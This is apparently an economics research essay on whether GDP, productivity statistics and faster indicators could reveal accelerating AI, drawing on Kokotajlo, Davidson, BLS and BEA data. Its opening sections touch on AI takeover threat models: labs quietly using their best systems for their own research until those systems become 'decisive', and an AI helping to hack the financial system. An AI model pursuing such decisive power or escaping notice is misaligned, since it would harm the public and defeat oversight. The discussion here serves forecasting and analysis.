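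Kokotajlo also describes "hoarding tech". In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep most of the best AI research to themselves, so GDP would not accelerate even though the technology to speed up the economy existed. A laboratory could have the same effect for a shorter time by using its best systems only for its own research. If it improved them quickly enough, it could reach far more dangerous capabilities before the earlier ones had spread through the economy.

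Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating nearly all the weak links in production, whereas damaging just one can be enough to cause great harm. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system even if it did little for most industries.

The historical evidence is less convincing. Kokotajlo notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth became much faster only around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he and a reader disagreed about whether growth was already unusual by 1700. Figures for world output that far back are rough reconstructions, and he warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

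### Would profitable systems appear in the economy first?

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that AI offers many more ways to make money than to take power. Companies would sell useful systems long before anyone had a decisive one, so AI should have some effect on the economy first. He replies that noticeably speeding up the economy might require automating, say, 30 percent of the tasks people do, and that those could include enough to make AI decisive.

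In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of intellectual work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, or roughly 10 percent of world GDP, if people used it wherever it was profitable. In his simulations, the median time from that level to AI that can automate all intellectual work is about three years.

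The effect on world output then depends on how fast people adopt AI in those three years. Using a tenth of its potential would raise output by about 1 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, while using all of it would have an obvious effect. Davidson's simulations leave out delays in deployment. He prefers to measure takeoff by the share of tasks AI could automate, because capabilities might grow explosively with little or no immediate effect on GDP.

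Revenue estimates published in 2026 support part of the objection. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that revenue from AI services rose almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025, so AI companies have not waited for decisive capabilities before selling their systems. The estimates are indirect, though, because Korinek and McKelvey assumed that revenue is 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to serve customers.

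GDP statistics show much less. AI investment added to growth in early 2026, but that reflects data center construction more than the use of AI. Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter was close to its average since mid-2022. Economic effects did come first, as the objection predicts, but they appeared in revenue and investment well before anyone could find them in productivity. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a much better guide than GDP.

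Evidence on research automation is weaker. Korinek and McKelvey write that labor grows more slowly than computing in their accounts partly because AI is becoming more useful for creating its successors. But they assume that the labor cost of AI services is 10 percent of computing costs and that data center staffing is constant. Their figures therefore can't show how much of the research AI does, or whether AI companies are keeping their best systems to themselves.

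Even a company that sells all its models can have much better ones than its customers do. Suppose it uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. If its algorithms improve threefold a year, its internal models are about 1.7 times as efficient as the ones it sells. If they improve 46-fold a year, the gap is almost sevenfold. Revenue would therefore become a less reliable guide to the company's capabilities as its research accelerated.

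The objection is therefore strongest for companies that progress gradually and need sales to pay for their next round of research. It is much weaker for a government, which can fund secret research with taxes. Regulation could also keep AI from raising GDP much, even without secrecy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives the example of governments that prevent AI from changing housing or medicine, so that a country has very capable AI but ordinary growth.

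### What normal GDP growth cannot distinguish

If GDP growth stays near its usual rate, at least three explanations remain possible.

| What is happening | Why GDP growth looks normal |
|---|---|
| AI has not accelerated | There is no extra output to measure |
| AI has accelerated only in research or military use | BEA records the spending, but not how much more the work achieves |
| Businesses have begun to adopt much better AI | The businesses that benefit are still too small a part of the economy |

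Suppose AI raises productivity by 20 percent in businesses that fully adopt it. Businesses that produce 1 percent of GDP fully adopt it in the first year, and that share doubles every year.

| Year | Share of GDP affected | Added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 0.2 point |
| 2 | 2 percent | 0.2 point |
| 3 | 4 percent | 0.4 point |
| 4 | 8 percent | 0.8 point |
| 5 | 16 percent | 1.6 points |

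For the first three years, the extra growth is no larger than an average revision to GDP, so an economist could wrongly conclude from accurate figures that AI had no effect.

Normal growth is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration that has only begun to spread. Suppose an economist considers three explanations equally likely: AI has not accelerated, the acceleration is confined to research or the military, or it has begun to spread. She gives two more years of normal growth a 95 percent probability under each of the first two explanations and 85 percent under the third. If growth is normal for those two years, she should lower the probability of the third only from 33 to 31 percent. The first two would each rise to about 35 percent, and she still could not use GDP to tell them apart.

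## How long it takes to recognise a faster trend

US labor productivity shrank at an annual rate of about 1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at about 4 percent in the second. Swings of this size are normal, so economists need many quarters of data to tell whether the underlying trend has changed. With a standard statistical test, they need about ten years to detect a rise of one percentage point in trend growth. When productivity growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, economists took about five years to agree that it had happened and why.

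### How many quarters a test needs

Suppose productivity has long grown by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and the average then rises to 2.5 percent. Each quarter's growth differs from the average by a random amount with standard deviation s. If these differences are independent, the average growth over n quarters has a standard deviation of s/√n.

An economist who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm should announce a faster trend only if growth over the n quarters exceeds the old average by at least 1.645 × s/√n. She also wants a good chance of noticing a rise that has happened. If the average has risen by d, she will notice it 80 percent of the time when d exceeds her threshold by a further 0.84 × s/√n. Adding the two amounts and solving for n gives

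n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / d)²

- n is the number of quarters after the change.
- z₁ is 1.645, for a one-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.
- z₂ is 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call the test's power.
- s is the standard deviation of quarterly growth, in percentage points at an annual rate.
- d is the rise in average growth, in percentage points.

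The value of s depends on the period. It was about 2.0 points over the ten quarters to mid-2026 in the business-sector data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026. Convex Trade's *Nonfarm Productivity*, a copy of FRED's data, lists nonfarm growth for every quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026 except the second quarter of 2020. Those figures give an s of 3.0 points for the whole period and 2.0 for 2023 onward. The rates in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) ranged only from 0.3 to 2.7 percent over five calm quarters from early 2016. That gives an s of 0.9, but five quarters are too few to rely on. A middle value of 2.5 points is reasonable for a period that might include a mild recession.

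| Rise in average growth | s = 2.0 | s = 2.5 | s = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 point | 99 quarters | 155 quarters | 223 quarters |
| 1 point | 25 quarters | 39 quarters | 56 quarters |
| 3 points | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
| 17 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

The figures are rounded to the nearest quarter, with a minimum of one quarter. Because d is squared, halving the rise quadruples the wait. A moderate economy-wide acceleration would take between 6 and 14 years to detect, and one half as large would take at least 25 years.

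The economist might notice earlier by luck. With s at 2.5, a one-point rise has a 50% chance of passing the test after 17 quarters, or a little over four years, and a 20% chance of still failing after 39 quarters, or almost ten years.

### What lengthens the wait

The formula assumes that quarters are independent, that the economist knows the old average exactly and knows when the change began, and that nobody will revise the data. The table relaxes each assumption separately, with s at 2.5.

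| Assumption | Quarters to detect 1 point | Quarters to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 39 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between successive quarters | 58 | 6 |
| Correlation of −0.2 between successive quarters | 26 | 3 |
| Old average estimated from 48 quarters | 198 | 5 |
| 20 possible starting dates | 83 | 9 |
| Added revision errors of 2.17 points | 68 | 8 |

Serial correlation means that growth in one quarter is related to growth in the next. If strong quarters tend to follow strong ones, several in a row are weaker evidence of a new trend. When the correlation between successive quarters is r and fades steadily over longer gaps, n must be multiplied by about (1 + r)/(1 − r). If strong quarters tend to precede weak ones, r is negative and the wait is shorter. In Convex Trade's figures for 2023 onward, r is close to zero, though 13 quarters are too few to rule out a moderate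 correlation in either direction.

Four-quarter growth rates published each quarter are strongly serially correlated because they overlap. The rate for the third quarter of 2026 shares three of its four quarters with the rate for the second, so two strong rates in a row are not two independent confirmations of a faster trend.

Uncertainty about the old average can greatly delay recognition of a small rise in growth. The 48 quarters from late 2007 to late 2019 are a natural comparison for recent growth, but with s at 2.5, their average has a standard error of 0.36 point. New data can't reduce that error, so a one-point rise would take almost 50 years to confirm. The error makes little difference to how long it takes to confirm a three-point rise, because the rise is so much larger.

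Economists also rarely know when a change began. If they test 20 possible dates at the 5 percent level and the tests are independent, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5 percent, they have to raise z₁ from 1.645 to about 2.81 for each date. This correction is too strict when the periods tested overlap, as they usually do, so detecting a one-point rise would take somewhere between 39 and 83 quarters.

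Choosing the date after seeing the data can produce almost any conclusion. Convex Trade's figures give these averages for periods that end in the first quarter of 2026:

| First quarter included | Average productivity growth |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | 1.5 percent |
| First quarter of 2022 | 1.6 percent |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 2.4 percent |
| First quarter of 2023 | 2.6 percent |

Productivity fell sharply in the first half of 2022. Including those two quarters makes recent growth look much like growth in the 2010s, and leaving them out makes it look like a boom.

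Finally, revisions are another source of error. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, compared BLS's first estimates for 2000 to 2015 with its estimates five years later. The revisions had a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points, almost as large as s. Most of them came from output, where revisions took about five years to become small, compared with about two for hours.

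The table's figure of 68 quarters was calculated as if each revision were an independent error on top of the normal variation in growth. That is probably too pessimistic, because revisions partly add variation that the first estimates missed, and some errors cancel between neighbouring quarters. But Glaser and colleagues also found that BLS revised growth down by an average of 0.32 point over the five years, and more quarters of data would not reduce an average error of that kind. If it happened again, an economist comparing new, unrevised figures with old, revised ones would see a one-point rise when the true rise was less than 0.7 point.

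Since 2021, BLS has published a range for early revisions, but it covers only the first few months. According to BLS, the third estimate of productivity growth is between 1.0 percentage point below and 1.4 percentage points above the first about 80 percent of the time. An economist trying to recognise a new trend needs the wider five-year range.

### The productivity jump of 2020

According to the formula, one quarter is enough to detect a 17-point rise. But productivity grew at an annual rate of 17.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020 because the pandemic had closed much of the economy, not because explosive growth had begun.

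*Interpreting volatility in quarterly labor productivity* (Gianna Fenaroli, BLS, 2023) explains how productivity rose while output fell. Output fell at an annual rate of 35.0 percent and hours fell at 44.6 percent, leaving 65.0 percent of output and 55.4 percent of hours. Dividing 65.0 by 55.4 gives 1.173, so output per hour rose at an annual rate of 17.3 percent.

Hours fell further than output partly because many of the people who stopped working had low-paid jobs. Suppose a lawyer produces $100 an hour and a waiter produces $20, an average of $60. If the restaurant closes, the average rises to $100 even though the lawyer works no faster. After such workers returned in the third quarter, *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected*, investingLive's report from November 2020, concluded that the lockdown and reopening made it impossible to separate signal from noise. The report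 put second-quarter growth at 10.6 percent. BLS later raised that figure, one of the most extreme in its records, by almost seven points.

The jump also makes later changes harder to detect. Adding that one quarter to Convex Trade's series raises s from 3.0 to 4.3 points, so detecting a one-point rise takes 114 quarters instead of 56. Economists usually leave out such quarters or give them less weight, but they then have to decide which extreme figures to treat this way, and the first quarter of explosive growth would also look like an outlier.

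Smaller jumps are common. Fenaroli counts 43 quarters since 1947 in which productivity grew at an annual rate of 6 percent or more, about one in seven. Even several strong quarters in a row may not mean the trend is faster. As the economy came out of recession in 2009, productivity grew at 9.1, 6.0 and 5.9 percent in successive quarters, because output stopped falling while companies continued to cut hours. But growth from late 2007 to late 2016 averaged 1.1 percent a year in figures BLS published in 2017, compared with 2.7 percent from 2001 to 2007.

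Checking output and hours separately would have prevented both mistakes. Output would soar in explosive growth, but it collapsed in 2020 and was still falling in early 2009. Measuring productivity growth over four quarters also helps. In the second quarter of 2020 it was 5.2 percent, which was high but far below 17 percent. An economist who wanted to avoid a false alarm like the one in 2020 would probably wait for two to four quarters of very fast output growth before calling it explosive.

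### Filters and regime-switching models

Economists who track productivity usually rely on models that update an estimate of the trend every quarter, rather than on a single test.

The Kalman filter, in its simplest form, moves the estimate part of the way toward each new figure:

New trend estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

The fraction k depends on how much the trend typically changes compared with the noise in the data. If the trend typically changes by 0.1 point a quarter and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best value of k is about 0.04. After a sudden one-point rise in the trend, the estimate would on average reflect half of the rise after 17 quarters and 80 percent after 39.

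*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) found that such a filter, using only the data available on each date, closely matched how professional forecasts of long-run growth changed after the slowdown of the 1970s and the acceleration of the 1990s. Both times, forecasters changed their views gradually over several years. This was reasonable because the data were noisy, and anyone who reacted faster would also have reacted to many changes that turned out to be temporary.

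A filter with a small k would be slow to register explosive growth. If growth rose by 17 percentage points and stayed there, the trend estimate would rise by only about 2.6 points in the first year. The filter assumes that the trend never jumps, so an economist would have to notice that the figures no longer fitted the model and stop using the filter.

Regime-switching models allow for jumps. They assume that the economy is in one of a few states, such as slow growth or fast growth, and calculate the probability of each. Suppose growth averages 1.5 percent in the slow state and 3.0 percent in the fast one, and s is 2.5 in both. A new quarter with growth of x multiplies the odds of the fast state by

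exp[(3.0 − 1.5) × (x − 2.25) / 2.5²]

Growth above the midpoint of 2.25 percent raises the odds that the economy is in the fast state, and growth below it lowers them. If the economy has just entered the fast state, the odds typically rise by about 20 percent each quarter. An economist who initially gave the fast state a 5 percent probability would take about 29 quarters to reach 90 percent.

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reduced the noise by adding other data. In the long run, workers' pay and households' consumption should grow with productivity, but the three fluctuate for partly different reasons. So they estimated a single trend from productivity, pay and consumption, and used hours worked to allow for the business cycle. If the extra data halved the noise, the odds in the example would double every quarter instead of rising by 20 percent,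 and the wait would fall from 29 quarters to seven. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich reported that their model could detect a change in trend within a year or two.

That is much faster than the forecasters of the 1990s were, but Kahn and Rich built their model after economists knew about the changes it was meant to detect. Its two-state version is also better suited to an economy that moves between familiar growth rates than to one that enters a new state.

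AI could also weaken the link between pay and productivity, which the model relies on. If AI replaced workers, productivity could rise for years while pay lagged behind. Labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports was the lowest since 1947. In a model that assumes pay keeps up with productivity, weak pay could count as evidence that faster productivity growth was temporary.

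### The acceleration of the 1990s

The MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to settle the question he raised. US productivity growth did not pick up until around the end of 1995, so for much of that time there was no acceleration to find. According to Syverson's Economic Innovation Group essay, growth then averaged nearly 3.0 percent a year until 2004, about twice the average of the previous two decades.

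The official figures did not show the faster trend at first. In 1996 they put recent productivity growth at roughly 1 percent a year. In January of that year, BEA had stopped valuing output at the prices of a fixed year and begun updating the prices continually. This change also lowered estimates of recent GDP growth, because the fixed prices had given computers too much weight as they became cheaper.

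The unemployment rate was then only a little above 5 percent, and several officials at the Federal Reserve wanted to raise interest rates. If productivity was growing by only 1 percent a year, a tight labor market would soon push up wages, companies' costs and prices. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, argued that the productivity figures must be too low. His reasoning follows from the relationship between prices, pay and profit margins:

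Productivity growth ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of prices + growth of profit margins

Here the profit margin is the ratio of prices to labor costs per unit of output. Suppose pay rose by 3.5 percent and prices by 2 percent. If productivity had grown by only 1 percent, margins would have shrunk by about half a percent. Yet companies were reporting strong profits and said they could not raise prices. If margins had instead grown by half a percent, productivity would have grown by 2 percent.

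Greenspan also asked his staff to examine the figures by industry. Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found that, according to official data, productivity in several service industries had been falling for many years. These businesses were unlikely to have become steadily less efficient while buying more computers, so the statistics probably understated their output. In September 1996 the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged.

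Revised data later supported Greenspan, putting productivity growth in 1996 above 2 percent. However, Corrado and Slifman's evidence supported an acceleration less strongly than it seemed to, because a constant measurement error cannot hide a change in growth. Greenspan's evidence on profits and prices was more relevant because it concerned conditions at the time.

In October 1999, BEA published a comprehensive revision that counted software as investment and applied improved consumer price indexes to earlier years. Together with new source data, these changes raised estimated GDP growth in the 1990s by several tenths of a percentage point a year, and BLS raised its productivity figures in the following weeks. Glaser and colleagues note, however, that adding companies' in-house software greatly increased the level of GDP but changed its growth only slightly.

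Economists still disagreed about the cause. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 1999 that the lasting improvement was almost entirely in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, and that the rest of the acceleration came from an ordinary economic upswing. In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel at the Federal Reserve, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, estimated that much of the acceleration came from information technology. Productivity growth then stayed strong through the 2001 recession, which made a temporary upswing a much less likely explanation.

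| Date | Event | Time since the acceleration began |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | Productivity growth picks up | – |
| September 1996 | Greenspan argues that the official figures are too low | 9 months |
| October 1999 | BEA revises GDP and counts software as investment | Almost 4 years |
| 2000 | Studies attribute much of the acceleration to information technology | 4 to 5 years |
| Early 2000s | Most economists agree | 5 years or more |

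According to Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, economists came to agree that making computers and related equipment was the main source of TFP growth from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. They also agreed that producing and investing in information technology accounted for more than a quarter of economic growth in those years, and that there was little evidence of wider benefits, such as higher TFP in the industries that used computers most. Highfill and Samuels attribute the agreement to more data, better statistics, new research, and faster production and use of the technology. BLS, for example, had adopted hedonic price indexes for more types of equipment and had started to measure the services of computer capital.

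The test formula gives a similar delay. If average growth rose by 1.5 points and s was 2.5, detection would have taken about 17 quarters, from the end of 1995 to early 2000.

Greenspan needed less than a year because he used other evidence, but this is a single success, and people remember it partly because he was right. If such evidence is wrong, acting on it can keep interest rates too low and lead to inflation. Fay describes the opposite risk. If new investment appears not to pay off, policymakers may conclude that the economy has little room to grow and raise interest rates, making it harder for companies to adopt the technology.

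### Productivity growth in late 2026

According to the first estimates, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1 percent over the year. In the regime-switching example, an economist who started with equal odds on slow and fast growth would raise the probability of fast growth to 58 percent if she used only the quarterly figure, but lower it to 46 percent if she used all four quarters.

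A faster trend is easier to recognise over a longer period. The Tribune reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The table shows the probability of an average this high over those 27 quarters if the underlying rate had stayed at 1.5 percent.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| s = 2.0 | 3 percent |
| s = 2.5 | 7 percent |
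| s = 2.5, with the 2007–2019 average also uncertain | 12 percent |
| s = 4.3, including the jump of 2020 | 20 percent |

The evidence for faster growth is suggestive but not conclusive. With s at 2.5, a rise of 0.7 percentage points would take 79 quarters to detect reliably. Counting from the end of 2019, that would be late 2039.

The comparison also depends on the 2007–2019 period, which was unusually weak. The August 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives average growth of 2.1 percent a year since 1947. By that standard, growth since 2019 has only been normal, and an economist could equally say that the slowdown after the financial crisis has ended.

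Revisions have changed the recent average more than new data have. In January 2026, using data through the third quarter of 2025, the Productivity Institute put average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.0 percent. Four more quarters with average growth of 2.1 percent would barely have changed that average, so nearly all of the increase to 2.2 percent must have come from revisions to earlier quarters.

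Greenspan's argument about profits is less useful now than it was in 1996. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.6 percent while the sector's output prices rose 4.7 percent, according to the August release. Companies could therefore have increased their profits by raising prices faster than pay, without any hidden productivity growth.

### Is AI the cause?

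The argument that AI caused the faster productivity growth is based partly on timing. Spending on AI infrastructure was obvious in the national accounts by 2025, companies were adopting AI faster, and productivity growth continued at its higher rate. Syverson argues in his Economic Innovation Group essay that AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the acceleration lasts. He also notes that TFP follows the same broad pattern as labor productivity, which makes it less likely that the acceleration came simply from workers having more equipment.

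Output has grown while hours worked have barely changed. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research group of a job-search company, interprets this as an emerging structural shift. It lists greater efficiency, better matching of workers to jobs and early effects of AI as possible causes, without choosing among them.

According to ColoradoBiz, economists in early 2026 credited AI investment with raising output while hiring slowed. Productivity had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the fastest pace in two years. The August 2026 release put fourth-quarter growth at 1.6 percent, and BLS lowered that to 1.2 percent in November. AI's effect could not have appeared and disappeared that quickly, so much of the 4.9 percent must have come from something else.

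Explanations other than AI fit the start of the acceleration better. Productivity growth picked up a few months before the release of ChatGPT, which could be due to job changes during the pandemic. If workers moved to more productive companies, output per hour would rise without new technology. This explanation becomes weaker the longer the faster growth lasts, because a one-off move to better jobs raises the level of productivity but cannot raise its growth rate indefinitely.

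Slow hiring could also raise productivity growth temporarily. When sales recover, companies often have their existing staff do more before they hire, as they did in 2009. Productivity growth falls back once they start hiring. If hours worked began to grow by 1 or 2 percent a year and productivity growth stayed above 2 percent, slow hiring would be a poor explanation.

Industry figures do not settle the question. The Tribune reports that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so most of that quarter's gain probably came from outside manufacturing. Syverson finds that AI adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, which would be consistent with AI causing the gain, but the large gain in retail does not fit that explanation.

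The acceleration could have more than one cause. For example, job changes might explain the first two years, and AI might explain a growing share of the gains since then. An average for the whole period cannot separate these causes, so economists have compared industries instead.

### BEA's comparison of industries

Highfill and Samuels looked for an effect of AI in BEA's industry accounts by comparing industries that used it heavily with those that did not. They used 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023 and the model

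yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Dₛ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is an outcome, such as TFP growth, in industry i and year t. αᵢ allows for lasting differences between industries, and γₜ allows for events that affect every industry in a given year. Dₛ equals one if the industry is in a sector that uses AI heavily, and Postₜ equals one in 2022 and 2023. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed in AI-intensive industries than in others. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

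The surveys of AI use covered 19 broad sectors. Highfill and Samuels ranked them by the share of businesses that reported using AI in 2022 and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. These were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management, and education.

Annual TFP growth rose by 2.1 percentage points more in AI-intensive industries than in the others, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points more, but this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

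| Average annual growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 percent | 2.01 percent | +1.26 points |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 percent | −0.41 percent | −0.88 point |
| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 percent | 2.99 percent | +0.08 point |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.24 percent | 0.02 percent | −1.22 points |

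Labor productivity growth in AI-intensive industries hardly changed. Almost all of the 1.3-point difference arose because growth in the other industries nearly stopped. AI could still have helped by keeping growth from falling in the industries that used it, but this interpretation assumes that without AI, the aftermath of the pandemic would have affected software publishers and restaurants equally.

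The TFP result looks stronger, since TFP growth did rise in AI-intensive industries. As their output grew, these industries added fewer workers and purchased services than the model would otherwise have predicted. They also added less computer hardware, which Highfill and Samuels call "a bit of a puzzle".

The model's estimates also show that in AI-intensive industries, employment of workers under 25 grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster relative to those aged 25 to 44, while their relative hourly pay grew about 1.5 points more slowly. The employment result does not fit the idea that AI was already replacing entry-level workers by 2023, though Highfill and Samuels do not treat it as conclusive.

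The size of the TFP effect is hard to reconcile with how few companies used AI. Only 5.2 percent of businesses reported using it in 2022, including those that had only tested it, and a sector needed just over 7 percent to count as AI-intensive. Even if the businesses using AI were large enough to produce 20 percent of their industry's output, AI would have had to raise their TFP growth by more than 10 points a year to raise the industry's by 2.1 points. Other differences between the industries probably explain at least part of the result.

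Highfill and Samuels then repeated the analysis, classifying industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. They still treated 2022 and 2023 as the years in which AI might have had an effect.

| Difference in annual growth | Classed by AI use in 2022 | Classed by AI use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 2.1 points (standard error 0.6) | 0.9 point (standard error 1.0) |
| Labor productivity | 1.3 points (standard error 0.7) | 0.6 point (standard error 0.6) |

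Both estimates fell by more than half and were no longer statistically significant, though the only change to the AI-intensive group was that finance replaced education. A result that depends so much on one sector out of five is fragile. One sector matters this much partly because the study gives small industries the same weight as large ones.

Each classification has a weakness. The 2022 measure of AI use is closer to the technology of interest, but it comes from almost the same years as the growth figures. Companies that were already doing well may have had more money to try AI, in which case faster growth would have led to AI use. Using 2018 avoids this problem, but the 2018 survey measured older tools, such as speech recognition and sales forecasting. If the companies using these tools were not the ones that later benefited from chatbots, the estimate based on 2018 would be too low.

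The second estimate does not rule out an effect from AI, because its margin of error runs from about −1 to 3 points, which includes the first estimate. Both versions also found that labor contributed less to growth in AI-intensive industries than it otherwise would have. The evidence that these industries saved labor is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they became more productive.

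Neither version separates companies that make AI from those that use it. The information sector contains both, so a productivity gain at AI developers could look like a benefit to their customers. The study also has only two years of data after the assumed start of AI's effects, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the first year.

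## Measures that could show an acceleration sooner

Some measures of AI appear within weeks because they track how many businesses use AI, how much computing AI companies run, what customers pay, or what investors expect, rather than GDP or productivity. None of them measures the output of the whole economy. The table compares seven of these measures by who produces them, how soon they appear, what they cover, and whether they can separate faster AI research from wider use of AI.

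| Measure | Producer | Delay | Coverage | Separates research from use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of firms' AI use | Census Bureau | Less than a month | Share of US businesses using AI | No, covers only use |
| Planned statistics on the AI economy | BEA | Perhaps a year | Production of AI | Partly, by cost |
| "AI GDP" | Two economists | About four months | Computing and AI services | No, assumes the split |
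| Proposed index of AI usage | AI providers and agencies | Almost none | Customers' use, by industry and region | Only if providers add their own use |
| Index of research automation | Anthropic | About a month | One company's research | Covers only research |
| AI companies' revenue | The companies | Weeks, if they publish it | Sales to customers | No, covers only sales |
| Real interest rates | Bond markets | None | Investors' expectations | No |

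### The Census Bureau's survey of AI use

The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and publishes results every two weeks, for a collection period less than a month old. The sample covers about 1.2 million employers, divided into panels of about 200,000, and 10 to 15 percent respond, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group.

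The survey is much less noisy than productivity growth. If 25,000 businesses answer and 18 percent of them use AI, the standard error is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 25,000) = 0.24 percentage point

The true error is larger because the answers are weighted to represent all businesses, but a rise of two or three points would still be clear within a few rounds. The low response rate is more likely to distort the estimated level of AI use than the trend. If businesses that use AI are more likely to respond, the survey overstates AI use in every round, but it misstates the change only if that tendency changes.

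The wording of the survey question has a larger effect. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use "in the production of goods and services" and started asking about its use in any business function. The reported share rose from 10 to 17 percent, which an economist unaware of the change could mistake for a sudden 70 percent increase in AI use.

On the new question, the share was about 18 percent in December 2025 and 22 percent eight months later, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The survey also asks businesses about their plans. Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, reports that just under 22 percent of firms in December 2025 thought they would probably be using AI within six months. That was close to what happened, though one accurate forecast is little evidence that the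 survey's forecasts are reliable.

The survey's main weakness is that it counts a shop owner who asks a chatbot for slogans the same as a software company that has handed most of its coding to AI. If every firm that already used AI started using it ten times as much, the share of firms using AI would not change. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so greater use per firm could matter more than new users. The unweighted share also ignores firm size. In 2018, fewer than 6 percent of firms regularly used AI, but the figure was 18 percent when weighted by employment, because those firms were much larger than average.

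Other surveys ask about the effects directly. Goldschlag cites a late-2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in which about 27 percent of workers said they had used generative AI at work in the past week. The time they reported saving equalled 1.4 percent of work hours. If employers had turned all of it into extra output, productivity would have been 1.4 percent higher, more than a moderate acceleration adds in its first year. But workers may have overestimated the time saved or spent it on longer breaks, and some of the extra output may have had no buyer.

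In a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, around 90 percent said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, but only about 40 percent expected no effect over the next three. If these executives are right about their own firms, the survey could show gains before BLS statistics do. However, executives who have just bought AI have an incentive to believe it works.

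The government's more detailed surveys are slow. The Annual Business Survey covers 300,000 to 850,000 businesses, but it does not ask about AI every year, and its results are about two years old when published. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI spending in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 round.

### BEA's planned statistics on the AI economy

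In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), announced that the agency would publish experimental statistics that year on the size of the American AI economy. They would cover AI production, including data-center construction, algorithm development and energy use. The statistics are a first step toward the satellite account BEA has been exploring.

Highfill and colleagues describe how BEA normally builds such an account. It finds the relevant product categories in its detailed tables, estimates what share of each belongs in the account, and then calculates the industries' output, employment and contribution to GDP. Estimating the shares is hard in an account of AI because no category contains only AI, and some categories are very broad. The tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws, for example, but put all engineering services in one category.

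BEA must also decide what counts as part of the AI sector, and data-center construction is one of the disputed cases. A wide definition would make the sector look large and mix a building boom with progress in AI, while a narrow one could leave out most of the spending. An AI account would also overlap with BEA's digital economy account, which put the digital economy at 10 percent of GDP in 2022, so the two could not be added together.

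BEA takes a long time to create new accounts because it has to consult experts at home and abroad, find and buy data, and obtain funding, usually from Congress or another agency. Highfill and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, so experimental figures in 2026 would be quick by BEA's standards. Turning them into a regular account may take much longer.

An AI account would improve coverage more than speed. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists estimates for 2022 that came out in December 2023, 11 months after the year ended. On the same schedule, BEA would publish an AI account for 2027 in late 2028, long after the first GDP figures for that year. A separate line for algorithm development would help economists see whether money was moving into research. If BEA valued that development at cost, however, the line wouldn't show what the money achieved.

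### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey have already built such an account by treating AI as a separate country that contains every data center and AI laboratory. Its GDP is the value of its final products, including the AI services it exports, minus its imports. In 2025 this was about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

| Component, billions of dollars | 2023 | 2025 |
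|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | + 27.7 | + 164.4 |
| Data-center labor | − 0.1 | − 0.4 |
| Electricity | − 2.3 | − 11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | − 1.9 | − 11.0 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 250.7 |

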